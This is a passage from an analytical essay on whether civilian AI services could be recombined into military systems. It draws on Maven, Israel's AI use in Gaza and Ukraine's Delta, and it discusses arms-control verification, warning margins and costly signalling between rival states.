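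An Associated Press investigation by Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025) found that the Israeli army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was almost 200 times as high in March 2024 as in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The starting level may have been tiny, and an army also uses cloud services for much besides targeting. But the investigation describes one use that contributed to targeting, in which the army transcribed and translated intercepted messages on Microsoft's cloud, then checked the results against its own targeting systems.

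One officer described catching two errors. The Arabic word for the grip of a grenade launcher is also a word for "payment". The software picked the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed it at first, so people who were discussing payments could have ended up on a target list. In the other case, the only incriminating item in several people's files was a spreadsheet called "finals", which turned out to list about 1,000 school pupils taking exams.

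Translation is one of Drexler's standard examples of a bounded service. Translating intercepted calls is much the same task as translating a tourist's questions, so the army didn't need to convert the service. This is the clearest evidence in the three cases that a civilian AI service can do military work unmodified, but it could do so only because the army already had intercepted calls to translate and a targeting system to receive the results.

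The companies describe their role differently. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the army had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. It withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit later that year. Google has said that its cloud contract with the Israeli government isn't aimed at sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. As at Minab, a supplier can make such statements sincerely without knowing how its services are used.

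The Israeli army did most of the assembly itself. Frenkel and Odenheimer (2025) reported in The New York Times that soldiers from Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit, worked on new AI tools with reservists who had civilian jobs at Google, Microsoft and Meta. A country with conscription can call up people who understand commercial AI instead of hiring them, and A could do the same.

### Ukraine's drones, Starlink and Delta

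Ukraine has relied more than the others on things anyone can buy. In the first months after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, its soldiers scouted with small camera drones made by the Chinese company DJI and normally used to film weddings and survey roofs. They sent video and messages through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The first terminals arrived about two days after a Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk for them on Twitter.

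Delta combines much of this information. Volunteers from Aerorozvidka, a group that had flown drones for the army since Russia's first invasion in 2014, began developing the software several years before the full-scale war, and the Defence Ministry later took it over. A soldier opens Delta on a laptop or tablet and sees a shared map with drone video, satellite pictures and reports from other units. Someone who spots a tank can mark it for an artillery crew that doesn't know the drone's pilot. The Pentagon has pursued a similar network for years under the name CJADC2, and *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (Bondar, CSIS, 2024) treats Delta as a working counterpart.

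The government formally adopted Delta in February 2023 and allowed the ministry to keep it on cloud servers abroad, beyond the reach of Russian missiles. In August 2025 the ministry announced that all the armed forces had the system. As with Maven, the commercial parts arrived in days or months, but the software that joined them took years.

AI has a fairly small part in this system. Most drones still depend on their pilots' skill, according to Steckler, whose interviews included people with experience at the front, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. The AI that does help is narrow and cheap. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remain imprecise. Ukraine has also cut the time needed to test and approve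 a new drone from a year or two to as little as two weeks. One soldier said they simply stop using equipment that goes bad.

Civilian products brought weaknesses that their designers had little reason to worry about. DJI drones broadcast signals that a receiver made for police forces and airports could use to locate the pilot, which could get the pilot killed in war. Jamming cut the radio links so often that both armies began to fly drones on long fibre-optic cables. On 24 July 2025 a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it had gone down along the entire front. Joining everything on one map also gave attackers a single target. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers were sending Delta's users fake messages about security certificates to install malware.

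Steckler describes less dramatic problems connecting these systems. It takes hours of engineering to get new AI software working on drones that come from large factories, small workshops and 3D printers. Hundreds of systems share the airwaves at the front and interfere with one another, and units sometimes hit their own side. The mix of Western cloud services, Ukrainian data centres and computers near the front is already under strain as the army adds more AI. Part of Ukraine's arsenal also still depends on components from China, which sells to Russia as well.

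### What the three cases have in common

| | Maven | Israel's systems in Gaza | Delta and Ukraine's drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial parts** | Cloud computing, satellite images, Palantir's platform, Claude | Cloud storage, transcription, translation, general AI models | Camera drones, Starlink, cloud servers, drone components |
| **Military parts** | Drone video, intercepted signals, image-recognition models, target lists, weapons | Intercepted signals, targeting and tracking programs, weapons | Delta, artillery, attack drones |
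| **Who joined them** | ECS Federal, Palantir and the 18th Airborne Corps | Army units, with reservists from technology companies | Volunteers, then the Defence Ministry |
| **Time** | Nine years to the Iran war; at most 15 months to add Claude | Own targeting software by 2021; heavy use of commercial AI within six months of October 2023 | Several years before formal adoption in 2023; Starlink within days |
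| **Failures** | Poor recognition in bad weather; old data and missing links | Translation errors; by the officers' account, very brief human checks | Jamming, outages, phishing, interference |

The three cases show that armies can assemble a working military system from parts that different people made for different purposes, and that some of those parts can be ordinary civilian services. None of the three systems needed a unified agent or anything close to one.

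But all three armies built their systems openly for war. Maven had military contracts and exercises with several services and NATO allies, and it caused a public row when Google's employees protested and the company withdrew in 2018. Aerorozvidka's volunteers were already helping an army that was fighting. In each case soldiers could tell the engineers what they needed, and the system had real intelligence to work with. A's four services would start without soldiers' guidance or real intelligence. The cases therefore don't show that a government could convert a civilian programme secretly or quickly.

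These examples may also make assembly look easier than it is, since systems that never worked get less attention. But A would be starting later, so it could copy an arrangement that others spent years discovering and have AI agents write much of the connecting code. CSIS raises the possibility that the American government already uses Claude to write and test Maven's own software, but neither the government nor its suppliers have said so.

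### Mostly narrow applications

Steckler's study concludes that the American military's AI consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, so Maven has not given the United States an automated army. These applications have greatly increased the speed and scale of air strikes on Iran, but they haven't brought strategic success or changed how the United States fights.

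This finding partly supports the recomposition argument. If narrow services helped to hit 1,000 targets in a day, the narrowness of A's services shouldn't reassure B much. But the finding also gives B a reason for calm, because people still do most of the work between one service and the next, and many of them have to change what they do before a new connection is useful.

The study's best example of a failed combination, which has little to do with software, is the US Army's attempt to have Apache helicopter crews work with the Shadow, a drone that had scouted for ground brigades for years. Infantry units valued the Shadow. But Apache crews could take off quickly and fly in wind and rain that kept the drone on the ground, and its controls didn't fit into their cockpit, so using it added work for people who were already busy. The Army spent a decade, by Steckler's account, trying to use a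 good component in a job for which nobody had designed it.

A's shipping service might fail in the same way. It could produce excellent schedules and still be useless to a supply officer who had to retype them into an army system during an attack.

Using many drones at once adds a different difficulty. Human controllers can keep a few drones, helicopters and artillery shells out of one another's way, but their procedures don't suit crowded airspace. Someone also has to assign radio frequencies, and store and move batteries for every type of drone the army buys. A's planning and shipping services could help, but the army would first need usable data. In 2024 the manager of a US Army AI project described the Army's data as scattered and unlabelled.

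Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as the main case. This makes the problem look harder than it would be for software alone, since a planning service doesn't need a runway and can't collide with a helicopter. Steckler accepts that software tools are simpler to build and spread, and that commanders already use them widely in planning and intelligence. But he expects integrating these tools to remain a problem, even in a major war that removed most political and bureaucratic obstacles.

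Part of the reason is that a government can't order its officers to trust a program. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of one warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A's officers might well do the same with a program that had been booking berths for grain ships a month earlier.

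## How long conversion takes and what a rival would see

Every month A's officers spend learning to trust a new program gives B another month to notice and respond. Whether B has enough time depends on how long the whole conversion takes and how much of it B can see. Political scientists have studied both questions for older technologies, such as warships and pickup trucks.

### Why states can limit some weapons but not others

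Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why states have agreed to limit some weapons with civilian counterparts but failed to agree on others. An agreement has to let each side learn enough to catch the other cheating without revealing weaknesses that would matter in a war. Hickey applied this framework to foundation models, but it was developed to study actual weapons.

Distinguishability determines how closely a state has to look to tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe assess it by four attributes: physical properties, development path, deployment pattern and conversion speed. On physical properties, a battleship had large guns and heavy armour that merchant ships lacked, while some microbes with both peaceful and military uses are too small to see. On development path, a country that wants a nuclear bomb can do much the same work as one that wants electricity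 until it starts building the weapon itself. Deployment patterns made Soviet missiles identifiable because by the late 1960s they were going into hardened silos, while space rockets still flew from well-known launch sites. Conversion speed also varies. A mechanic can quickly mount a machine gun on a Toyota pickup, but adapting an air traffic radar for missile defence is slow because the military version has to be far more precise.

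Their other variable is integration, which here means how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy, not the joining of AI services. Integration grows as the technology takes on more tasks and as each extra unit gets cheaper. The more widely a technology is used, the more an inspection reveals. Inspectors at a civilian drone factory could learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, whereas a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about the country's tanks.

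Vaynman and Volpe applied the two variables to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Five changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Narrow use | Broad use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and combat aircraft. States often agree on limits, but rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see |
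| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States need close inspections and can sometimes accept them | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right the "dead zone". Its one agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing system of verification.

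Rockets and satellites provide the best evidence, because each changed category while the negotiating parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, stayed the same. In 1964 the two countries discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans demanded extensive inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets and missiles looked different and were kept at different sites. The Americans dropped the demand, and the two countries agreed on limits.

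Satellites, by contrast, became harder to bring under arms control. American analysts in 1966 thought it would be extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit. But later spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and American and Soviet forces had come to depend on satellites for many more tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Relations between the superpowers also changed during this period, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, so technology isn't the whole explanation.

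The evidence for the dead zone as a whole is thinner because it comes from only five cases, one of which is the pickup truck. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, but their case study mentions no government that wanted such a treaty.

### Why AI looks like a bad case

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict that it will end up in the dead zone. They expect any sign of a military purpose to be in the code, where a rival could find it only with access that would also expose secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest that states might do better to agree on how they behave than on what they may possess. But under such an agreement, a state could respond only after the damage was done.

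The prediction fits A's network service best, because cyber weapons are one of the cases. The United States and Russia discussed a ban on cyber weapons in 1996, but no agreement followed.

There is less data on A's other services, because Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out components, logistics and the means of production, none of which is a weapon on its own. They did rate a few examples, and judged railways, industrial manufacturing, semiconductors and high-performance computers all hard to distinguish and broadly used. States have never seriously tried to limit any of these by treaty, but that may be because countries gain so much from having more railways and factories, which is also why Vaynman and Volpe excluded them. Nobody knows how a negotiation over route planners would go if two governments wanted it to succeed.

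### Services and agents compared

We can also use the four attributes to check whether B could read A's intentions any better if A used separate services instead of a unified agent.

Services and agents differ little physically, since both are software and run on the same kinds of chip. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a training cluster of thousands of advanced chips as an industrial installation, with power, cooling and a concentrated supply chain that outsiders can monitor. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. B might see A train a powerful unified agent or, equally, a foundation model for its four services. Small specialised models could be harder to notice than either.

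Development paths differ more, at least for services that are narrow by training. To turn a model that knows only cargo routes into one that plans attacks on bridges, A would have to gather new data and retrain it, which a shipping company has no reason to do. A unified agent's general training serves both civilian and military purposes, and the specifically military part comes at the end, as in a nuclear programme. The same is true of services that are narrow by permission, so narrow services lose this advantage if A builds them on a foundation model.

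The way services are deployed also favours them to some extent. A would have to make new connections, such as one from the shipping service to a database of B's bridges, whereas a unified agent that already runs the economy may have most of the access it needs. However, A would already have made many of the necessary connections for trade, and B would need a spy or an intrusion to see any new ones, because they would be inside A's networks.

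Separate services should reassure B mainly because they take longer to convert. To convert an agent, A needs military data, hardware and a new instruction. To convert services, A needs the same data and hardware, but it also has to integrate the services and train officers to use the result. If that extra work takes eight months, choosing services gives B up to eight more months. This advantage shrinks as AI agents make integration easier, while the drones and munitions take as long to make under either design. A might also struggle to redirect an agent whose goals it didn't fully control, but that delay would hardly reassure B.

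### The warning margin

B's position depends on A's conversion time and on two delays on B's side. Time to notice runs from A's decision to militarise its services until B realises what is happening, and time to respond runs from then until B has an effective defence or countermeasure. The warning margin is what remains:

warning margin = conversion time − time to notice − time to respond

Suppose A needs eight months to integrate the software and then ten months for hardware and testing, a total of 18. B notices after six months and needs nine to respond, so it is ready in month 15, three months before A.

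Now suppose AI agents cut the software work by seven months, to one month. A is then ready in month 11, while B is still ready in month 15. B would have been ready three months before A, but is now ready four months after it, even though neither country has built a better weapon.

| How A does the work | Conversion time | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months of software, then 10 of hardware and testing | 18 months | 3 months |
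| 1 month of software, then 10 of hardware and testing | 11 months | −4 months |
| Software takes no time, then 10 months of hardware and testing | 10 months | −5 months |
| 8 months of software alongside 10 of hardware and testing | 10 months | −5 months |
| 1 month of software alongside 10 of hardware and testing | 10 months | −5 months |
| 8 months of software alongside 7 of hardware, then 3 of joint testing | 11 months | −4 months |

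However good A's software agents become, A can't have its system in less than the ten months it takes to make and test the equipment. If the hardware and software work run in parallel, the total is ten months even with slow integration, so faster integration saves no time. The last row is probably the most realistic, because A can build drones while its engineers are still writing code but can't test the whole system until both are finished. In that case, cutting the software work from eight months to one would save only one month, since the hardware would still take seven months before joint testing could start.

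The table assumes that B always notices after six months, which may be wrong. B might see nothing until A starts on the hardware, then notice two months later. If the software takes eight months and the hardware follows, B notices after ten months and the margin is 18 − 10 − 9 = −1. If the software takes one month, B notices after three and the margin is 11 − 3 − 9 = −1. The margin is the same because the software work delays A's system and B's discovery equally. Faster integration therefore hurts B only if B would have noticed slower integration while it was under way.

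AI can also speed up B's response. If six of B's nine months are software work and agents cut those six to one, B needs only four months. If A's conversion takes 11 months and B notices after six, B finishes with a margin of 11 − 6 − 4 = 1 month. This helps only if B's agents are about as good as A's, and it doesn't shorten the time B's factories need.

The ten-month floor could also be lower. A already has armed forces, so it could put new software into drones and radars it owns. It could also shorten its testing, as Ukraine did with new drones. A's network service needs hardly any hardware, so the floor for converting it could be very low. The recomposition argument is therefore most worrying for cyber operations and for improvements to weapons A has already bought, and least worrying for a force A would have to build from nothing.

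Pruet and colleagues propose a related measure, Compute Mobilization Latency, which is the time between a government deciding to harness the country's computing power and having that power available. A country with many scattered data centres might have more chips than its rival and still take longer to put them to military use. The measure captures only part of conversion time, because having the computers ready doesn't produce munitions. Pruet and colleagues also argue that a state is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to respond. B's estimate of its margin can therefore matter as much as the true figure, and B has to estimate A's conversion time without having seen A attempt it.

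No formula can determine how large a margin B should insist on. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from seismologists, who couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake.

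### What conversion would leave behind

A would have to do several things that a purely civilian programme wouldn't, and each might leave a trace.

| Trace | What B might notice | What AI could hide or shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Military data | Mapping flights, weapons trials, requests to army units for stock records | Simulation could replace some trials |
| Munitions | Explosives plants, storage bunkers, purchases of guidance parts | Little, though better production methods could shorten supply chains |
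| Exercises | Troop movements, live fire, radio traffic | Staffs can rehearse plans in simulation, but crews still need live practice |
| Secure networks | New data centres, power lines, building contracts | More efficient models need fewer chips |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, specialists who disappear into secret work, leaks | Agents could do the work of many engineers |

Most published work on detecting secret AI programmes focuses on data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. That is hard to conceal on a public grid, though a large aircraft carrier's reactor can supply a similar amount. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining inspections with suppliers' records, infrared satellite images and social media posts, but predicts difficulty detecting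 sites that are underwater or very well secured.

These methods are better suited to finding a big training run than to finding recomposition. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, a military planning system on 1,000 H100s would draw 1.3 megawatts. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a site this small would be unremarkable. A might not even need a new site. Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States had more than five million chips dedicated to AI, and a country with that many could get 1,000 by diverting one in every 5,000. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about secret research. It describes such research as harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips.

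People are a better source of warning because they talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, equipment sellers and cooling technicians, and recommends interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. But AI agents could do much of the work of joining services, so fewer people would know about it. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. A would still need officers and drone crews, who are more numerous than software engineers and harder to replace, so agents would reduce the number of people involved mostly in the early months, when a warning would be most useful to B.

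Munitions are the hardest trace to hide, but a factory that could make them may look ordinary. The Treaty of Versailles limited arms production in Germany after the First World War, and Allied inspectors had to check the country's 7,000 factories. They were told to distinguish general machinery from machinery intended for weapons, but many machines could do either kind of work. According to a history of the inspections cited by Vaynman and Volpe, one firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors had to keep returning unannounced to check that nobody had converted a factory since the last visit, which only a defeated country would have accepted.

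AI would also help B's analysts by searching satellite images and trade records for oddities. Which side would gain more is uncertain. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model the contest with a Relative Advantage Index, which is the ability to conceal a nuclear programme minus the ability to detect one. They start concealment at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30, and a negative index favours the detector. These values are based on a general view that detection is currently ahead, not on measurements. The model is meant to compare scenarios rather than make predictions.

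Allison and Herzog expect concealment to improve smoothly, and very fast at first, because companies keep improving the general-purpose tools it relies on. Detection depends on governments and international agencies, which have tended to upgrade in jumps after something went wrong. If concealment rose to 60 while detection stayed at 50, the index would reach +10. A scandal might then push detection to 75 and bring the index down to −15. B's time to notice would therefore lengthen for years and shorten only after A, or somebody else, had taken B by surprise.

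### Reactors

Civilian nuclear power is the closest precedent for a programme that is peaceful today and could become military later. Most reactors run on uranium that enrichment plants have processed to contain between 3% and 5% of the isotope uranium-235. The same plants can keep enriching the uranium until it is good enough for a bomb. In 1957 the CIA judged that a country with large reactors and processing plants would need relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme.

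Inspectors could still get useful warning because every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually takes large facilities or gives off detectable emissions. Allison and Herzog note that the last stage, assembling the weapon, can happen in a small laboratory and is hard to observe, so inspections concentrate on the material. Recomposition has no such ingredient to monitor. The obvious candidate is AI chips, which A already has plenty of for civilian reasons. Munitions come closer, but A's army also buys those in peacetime.

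Even nuclear inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme until 1991, because they were checking the sites that Iraq had declared. B could make the same mistake if it inspected A's four services carefully and never learned about a fifth.

Nuclear inspections have also been easier for states to accept. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors. But in the records Vaynman and Volpe examined, the officials raised no concern about military secrets outside the nuclear programme, and they saw that inspections would help convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. A would have more reason to worry about exposing military secrets if inspectors examined a scheduling model that its army and merchant fleet shared.

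Proliferators have followed three strategies, which Allison and Herzog take from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state can hedge by building up its abilities legally and putting off the decision to make weapons, hide by building them in secret, or sprint by building them openly as fast as it can. Hedging is the hardest for B to deal with, because A's conversion time falls before A has decided to convert if it adopts common data formats, links its services for trade and keeps its drone factories flexible. The warning margin is measured from that decision, and by then A may have done most of the work of conversion without breaking a promise or even intending to prepare for it.

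### Airliners

In the early 1930s many governments worried that a country could turn its airliners into bombers. If so, a ban on military aircraft would favour the country with the biggest airline. When the World Disarmament Conference opened in 1932, the French war minister, André Tardieu, proposed putting civil aviation under international control and creating an international police force. According to a conference document published by the League of Nations (1932), international control would serve both world security and "indubitable economic interests".

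Britain took up the idea the following year. Anthony Eden told the conference in February 1933 that countries could abolish air forces only if they also controlled civil aviation, according to a press report headed *Regulation of Aviation*. The American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable. The plan was still before the conference's air committee in June 1935, when Eden told Parliament that there was no point in pressing for more talks until the governments had reached a wider understanding (Hansard, 1935).

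Politics was a serious obstacle at the World Disarmament Conference, even apart from the technology. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support in French archives for a contemporary's charge that those who drafted Tardieu's plan "did not mean to disarm at all". A proposal to control civilian technology can be a sincere safety measure or a way to make a rival look unreasonable.

The fear may also have focused on the wrong part of the industry. Vaynman and Volpe rate military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian ones throughout their history. A rating that covers more than a century could miss a few years in which a converted airliner was a real threat, but the two kinds of aircraft were clearly growing further apart. Airlines in the 1930s wanted comfort, safety and low running costs, while air forces wanted speed and agility.

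Time reported in the 1930s that Britain had sold Germany 80 Armstrong Siddeley aircraft engines, and that the British government replied curtly to a French suggestion that such engines could easily go into bombers. During the Second World War, the United States converted civilian industries to build military aircraft in huge numbers. Such quick conversion became impractical after the war, as aircraft grew more complicated and needed highly skilled workers and specialised plants.

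An AI service is more like the engine than the airliner. B may easily recognise A's finished system of drones, launchers and command posts, but be unable to tell which of A's models will end up inside it. The later history of aviation is mildly encouraging for B, since military and civilian products can become less alike as each is improved for its own purpose. But foundation models have so far made military and civilian AI more alike, because soldiers and office workers use the same ones.

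### 3D printers

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital file, and it can switch from making one part to another without new moulds or tools. Allison and Herzog expect such machines to make a weapons programme less visible. They cite Volpe's 2019 study of how the printers would affect the security dilemma between countries with nuclear programmes.

Volpe left open whether 3D printers would make it harder or easier to tell a civilian programme from a military one. They could make it harder, because the same machine can make parts for either, a design can be emailed, and the design file replaces some of an experienced machinist's skill. They could make it easier, because a digital machine can keep a record of everything it has made, which an inspector could check. Or they could change very little, because states have long been able to make centrifuge parts in simple workshops,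 and a better workshop might not alter anyone's plans. There was too little public evidence in 2019 to choose between these possibilities, so Volpe listed signs to watch for.

All three possibilities apply to A's services. If A's design service can send files straight to flexible factories, hardware work may take less than ten months and give a rival less to see. If the orchestrator records every call between services, A would have better evidence of peaceful use than any factory has been able to offer. If A's army can already plan its supply convoys well enough by hand, the shipping service might make little difference.

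Records wouldn't resolve every case, even if A handed them over. In an example from Volpe's study, an inspector at a civilian nuclear company finds a file for printing a plutonium sphere, and the company says the file is for an experiment. Similarly, B's inspectors might find that A's shipping service had planned a delivery of artillery shells, and A could truthfully reply that its army needs shells in peacetime too.

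## What a rival can infer from the choice of services

If A's delivery records can't show B whether the shells are for defence or for an invasion, B has to judge A's intentions from other evidence, including A's decision to build services instead of a unified agent. How much B can learn from that decision depends on whether a government planning a war would have chosen differently.

### Signals that are expensive to fake

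A government that plans to attack also has reason to promise peace, so promises alone reveal little. Jervis, and later the political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, looked for acts that are harder to fake. Their principle, called costly signalling, is that an act reassures a rival only if a hostile state would lose too much by copying it. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives the examples of cutting military spending, passing up an easy chance to expand, and buying mainly defensive weapons. These acts deprive a state of some of its means of conquering its neighbours, which is a fairly small loss if it only wants to be safe.

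A concession reassures a rival only if a hostile state would lose more by making it than a peaceful one would. Sinking half the navy would weaken any state, and a peaceful government might refuse because its coast would be undefended. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, expresses the condition in terms of risk, arguing that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

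Choosing services mainly delays a hostile A. If integrating them and training its officers takes eight months, a government that wants a war this year might prefer an agent. If AI agents cut the eight months to one, the same government could choose services with very little delay. A benign A loses nothing in either case, because it doesn't plan to convert the services to military use. Faster integration therefore both shortens B's warning and makes A's choice less informative about its intentions.

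### From even odds to 80%, or to 53%

B can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much A's choice of services should change the probability that A is benign. Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to be benign or hostile, and believes that 80% of benign states and 20% of hostile ones would choose services. Out of 100 states like A, 50 are benign, and 40 of those choose services. The other 50 are hostile, and 10 of those choose services. So 40 of the 50 states that choose services are benign, and seeing A choose services raises the probability that A is benign from 50% to 80%.

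If recomposition is easy enough that 70% of hostile states choose services, then 35 hostile states and 40 benign ones choose them. The probability that A is benign rises only to 40/75, or about 53%.

In general, let *p* be the probability B starts with, *b* the share of benign states that would choose services and *h* the share of hostile states that would. Then:

P(benign, given services) = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

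This is higher than *p* only if *b* is greater than *h*, so choosing services is reassuring only to the extent that benign states are more likely than hostile ones to do it. In the table, *b* is always 80%.

| Hostile states that would choose services | A is benign if it chooses services (B starts at 50%) | A is benign if it chooses services (B starts at 20%) | A is benign if it builds an agent (B starts at 50%) |
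|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 62% | 29% | 29% |
| 70% | 53% | 22% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

A rival that starts out distrustful ends up at even odds after the best signal in the table. The last column covers the choice to build an agent, which must alarm the rival if choosing services reassures it. Once services are easy to recombine, the rival learns less from either choice.

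Nobody has measured these shares, but they may be close together. If Drexler is right that customers gain nothing from an agent with open-ended goals, hostile governments will buy services too. If *b* and *h* were both near 100%, B would learn almost nothing from A's choice of services. To signal that it was benign, A would have to make a less commercially sensible choice, such as paying extra for a shipping model trained only on routes and cargoes when a general model was cheaper. A benign A would lose some money, but a hostile A would also lose a model it could use in a war.

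Refusals can also be evidence. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler argues that a state signals potential hostility if it understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it. By Bayes' rule, the strength of that signal depends on how often benign states would refuse too. Even if A is benign, it might refuse inspections to protect its army's secrets.

### How sure does B need to be?

Whether 53% or even 80% is enough depends on what B loses if it is wrong. Yoder and Haynes turned Kydd's model of the problem into a laboratory game. Two players, each either benign or hostile, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A benign player earns $1 if both cooperate, 67 cents if it defects while its partner cooperates, 33 cents if both defect, and nothing if only its partner defects. A hostile player earns $1 if it defects while its partner cooperates and 67 cents if both cooperate,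 so it always does better by defecting.

Suppose a benign player expects benign partners to cooperate and hostile ones to cheat. Cooperating then earns more on average if the partner is more than 50% likely to be benign, so 53% would be just enough. But if being cheated meant losing $3 instead of earning nothing, the threshold would rise to about 91%, and even 80% would be too low. A government that might lose a war is closer to the second case.

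In the experiment, the players first played a preliminary round with the same choices but different stakes. Kydd's theory predicts that this round builds trust best when the stakes are moderate. If the stakes are very low, hostile players cooperate too, because they give up little by doing so and can win trust to cheat later. Benign players are afraid to cooperate if the stakes are very high. Kydd argued that there is always a range in between where only benign players cooperate, and that very distrustful players need to start with smaller stakes.

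If the services are easy to convert to military use, A's choice of them resembles a low-stakes round, because a hostile A risks little by choosing them. Shutting down the network service would be a high-stakes move, and B would find it very hard to dismiss as a trick. But a benign A would probably refuse, because the shutdown would leave A's hospitals and banks open to B's hackers.

Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. When the preliminary stakes were a fifth of those in the main round, benign players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals. When the preliminary stakes were twice those in the main round, they sent almost 85%. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often after a preliminary round with moderate stakes, as Kydd expected.

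But trust was harder to build than the theory predicted, especially among players who began with little of it. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, so their choices are weak evidence of how ministers would behave. However, Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and states can't count on having them.

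People may also weigh good and bad news unequally. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents saw the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of hostility, but didn't see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If B's officials think the same way, a unified agent would alarm them more than services would reassure them, regardless of how much each should change their beliefs under Bayes' rule.

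### Judging capability alone

Offensive realists, who expect great powers to compete for power whatever their aims, think B shouldn't try to read A's intentions at all. They argue that states can almost never be confident about one another's intentions and have to plan for the worst. Sebastian Rosato made a similar argument in an article on what he called the inscrutable intentions of great powers, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to it in *Correspondence*. Glaser and Kydd hold that a rational state can't ignore a signal that hostile states are less likely to send. Their argument is logically stronger, but the experiment suggests that real people can be nearly as suspicious as offensive realists expect.

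Different parts of a government may also judge a rival differently. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) finds that leaders tend to rely on vivid information, such as their personal impressions of the adversary's leader, while intelligence agencies concentrate on the adversary's weapons. B's president might be reassured by a summit at which A's leader explained the choice of services, while B's intelligence service remained focused on the number of A's drone factories.

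If B considers only A's capability, A's choice of services matters only when it changes what A could do or how soon. Any extra conversion time helps B, whatever A intends.

B can also face a greater threat from A while trusting A more, if A's capability grows enough. Suppose B measures the threat as the chance that A is hostile multiplied by the harm A could do. Before A automates, the chance is 50% and the harm is 1 unit, so the threat is 0.5. If A's choice of services lowers the chance to 20% but the services triple the harm A could do, the threat rises to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

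### Why a peaceful government may not be enough

Even if B were certain that A's present government was benign, B would still have to consider future ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a hostile government takes over in A. The chance of at least one such takeover in ten years is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The new government would inherit the services, the links between them and the factories, but it would not have made its predecessor's promises.

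In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon described a commitment problem that would remain even if nobody's motives ever changed. A state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later have good reason to break. Suppose A and B share fishing waters, and both know that A will soon be much stronger. A would like to promise not to demand a larger share, but no court could enforce the promise. B may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, rather than a later attack by A.

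Fearon's model gives a condition for when B attacks:

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

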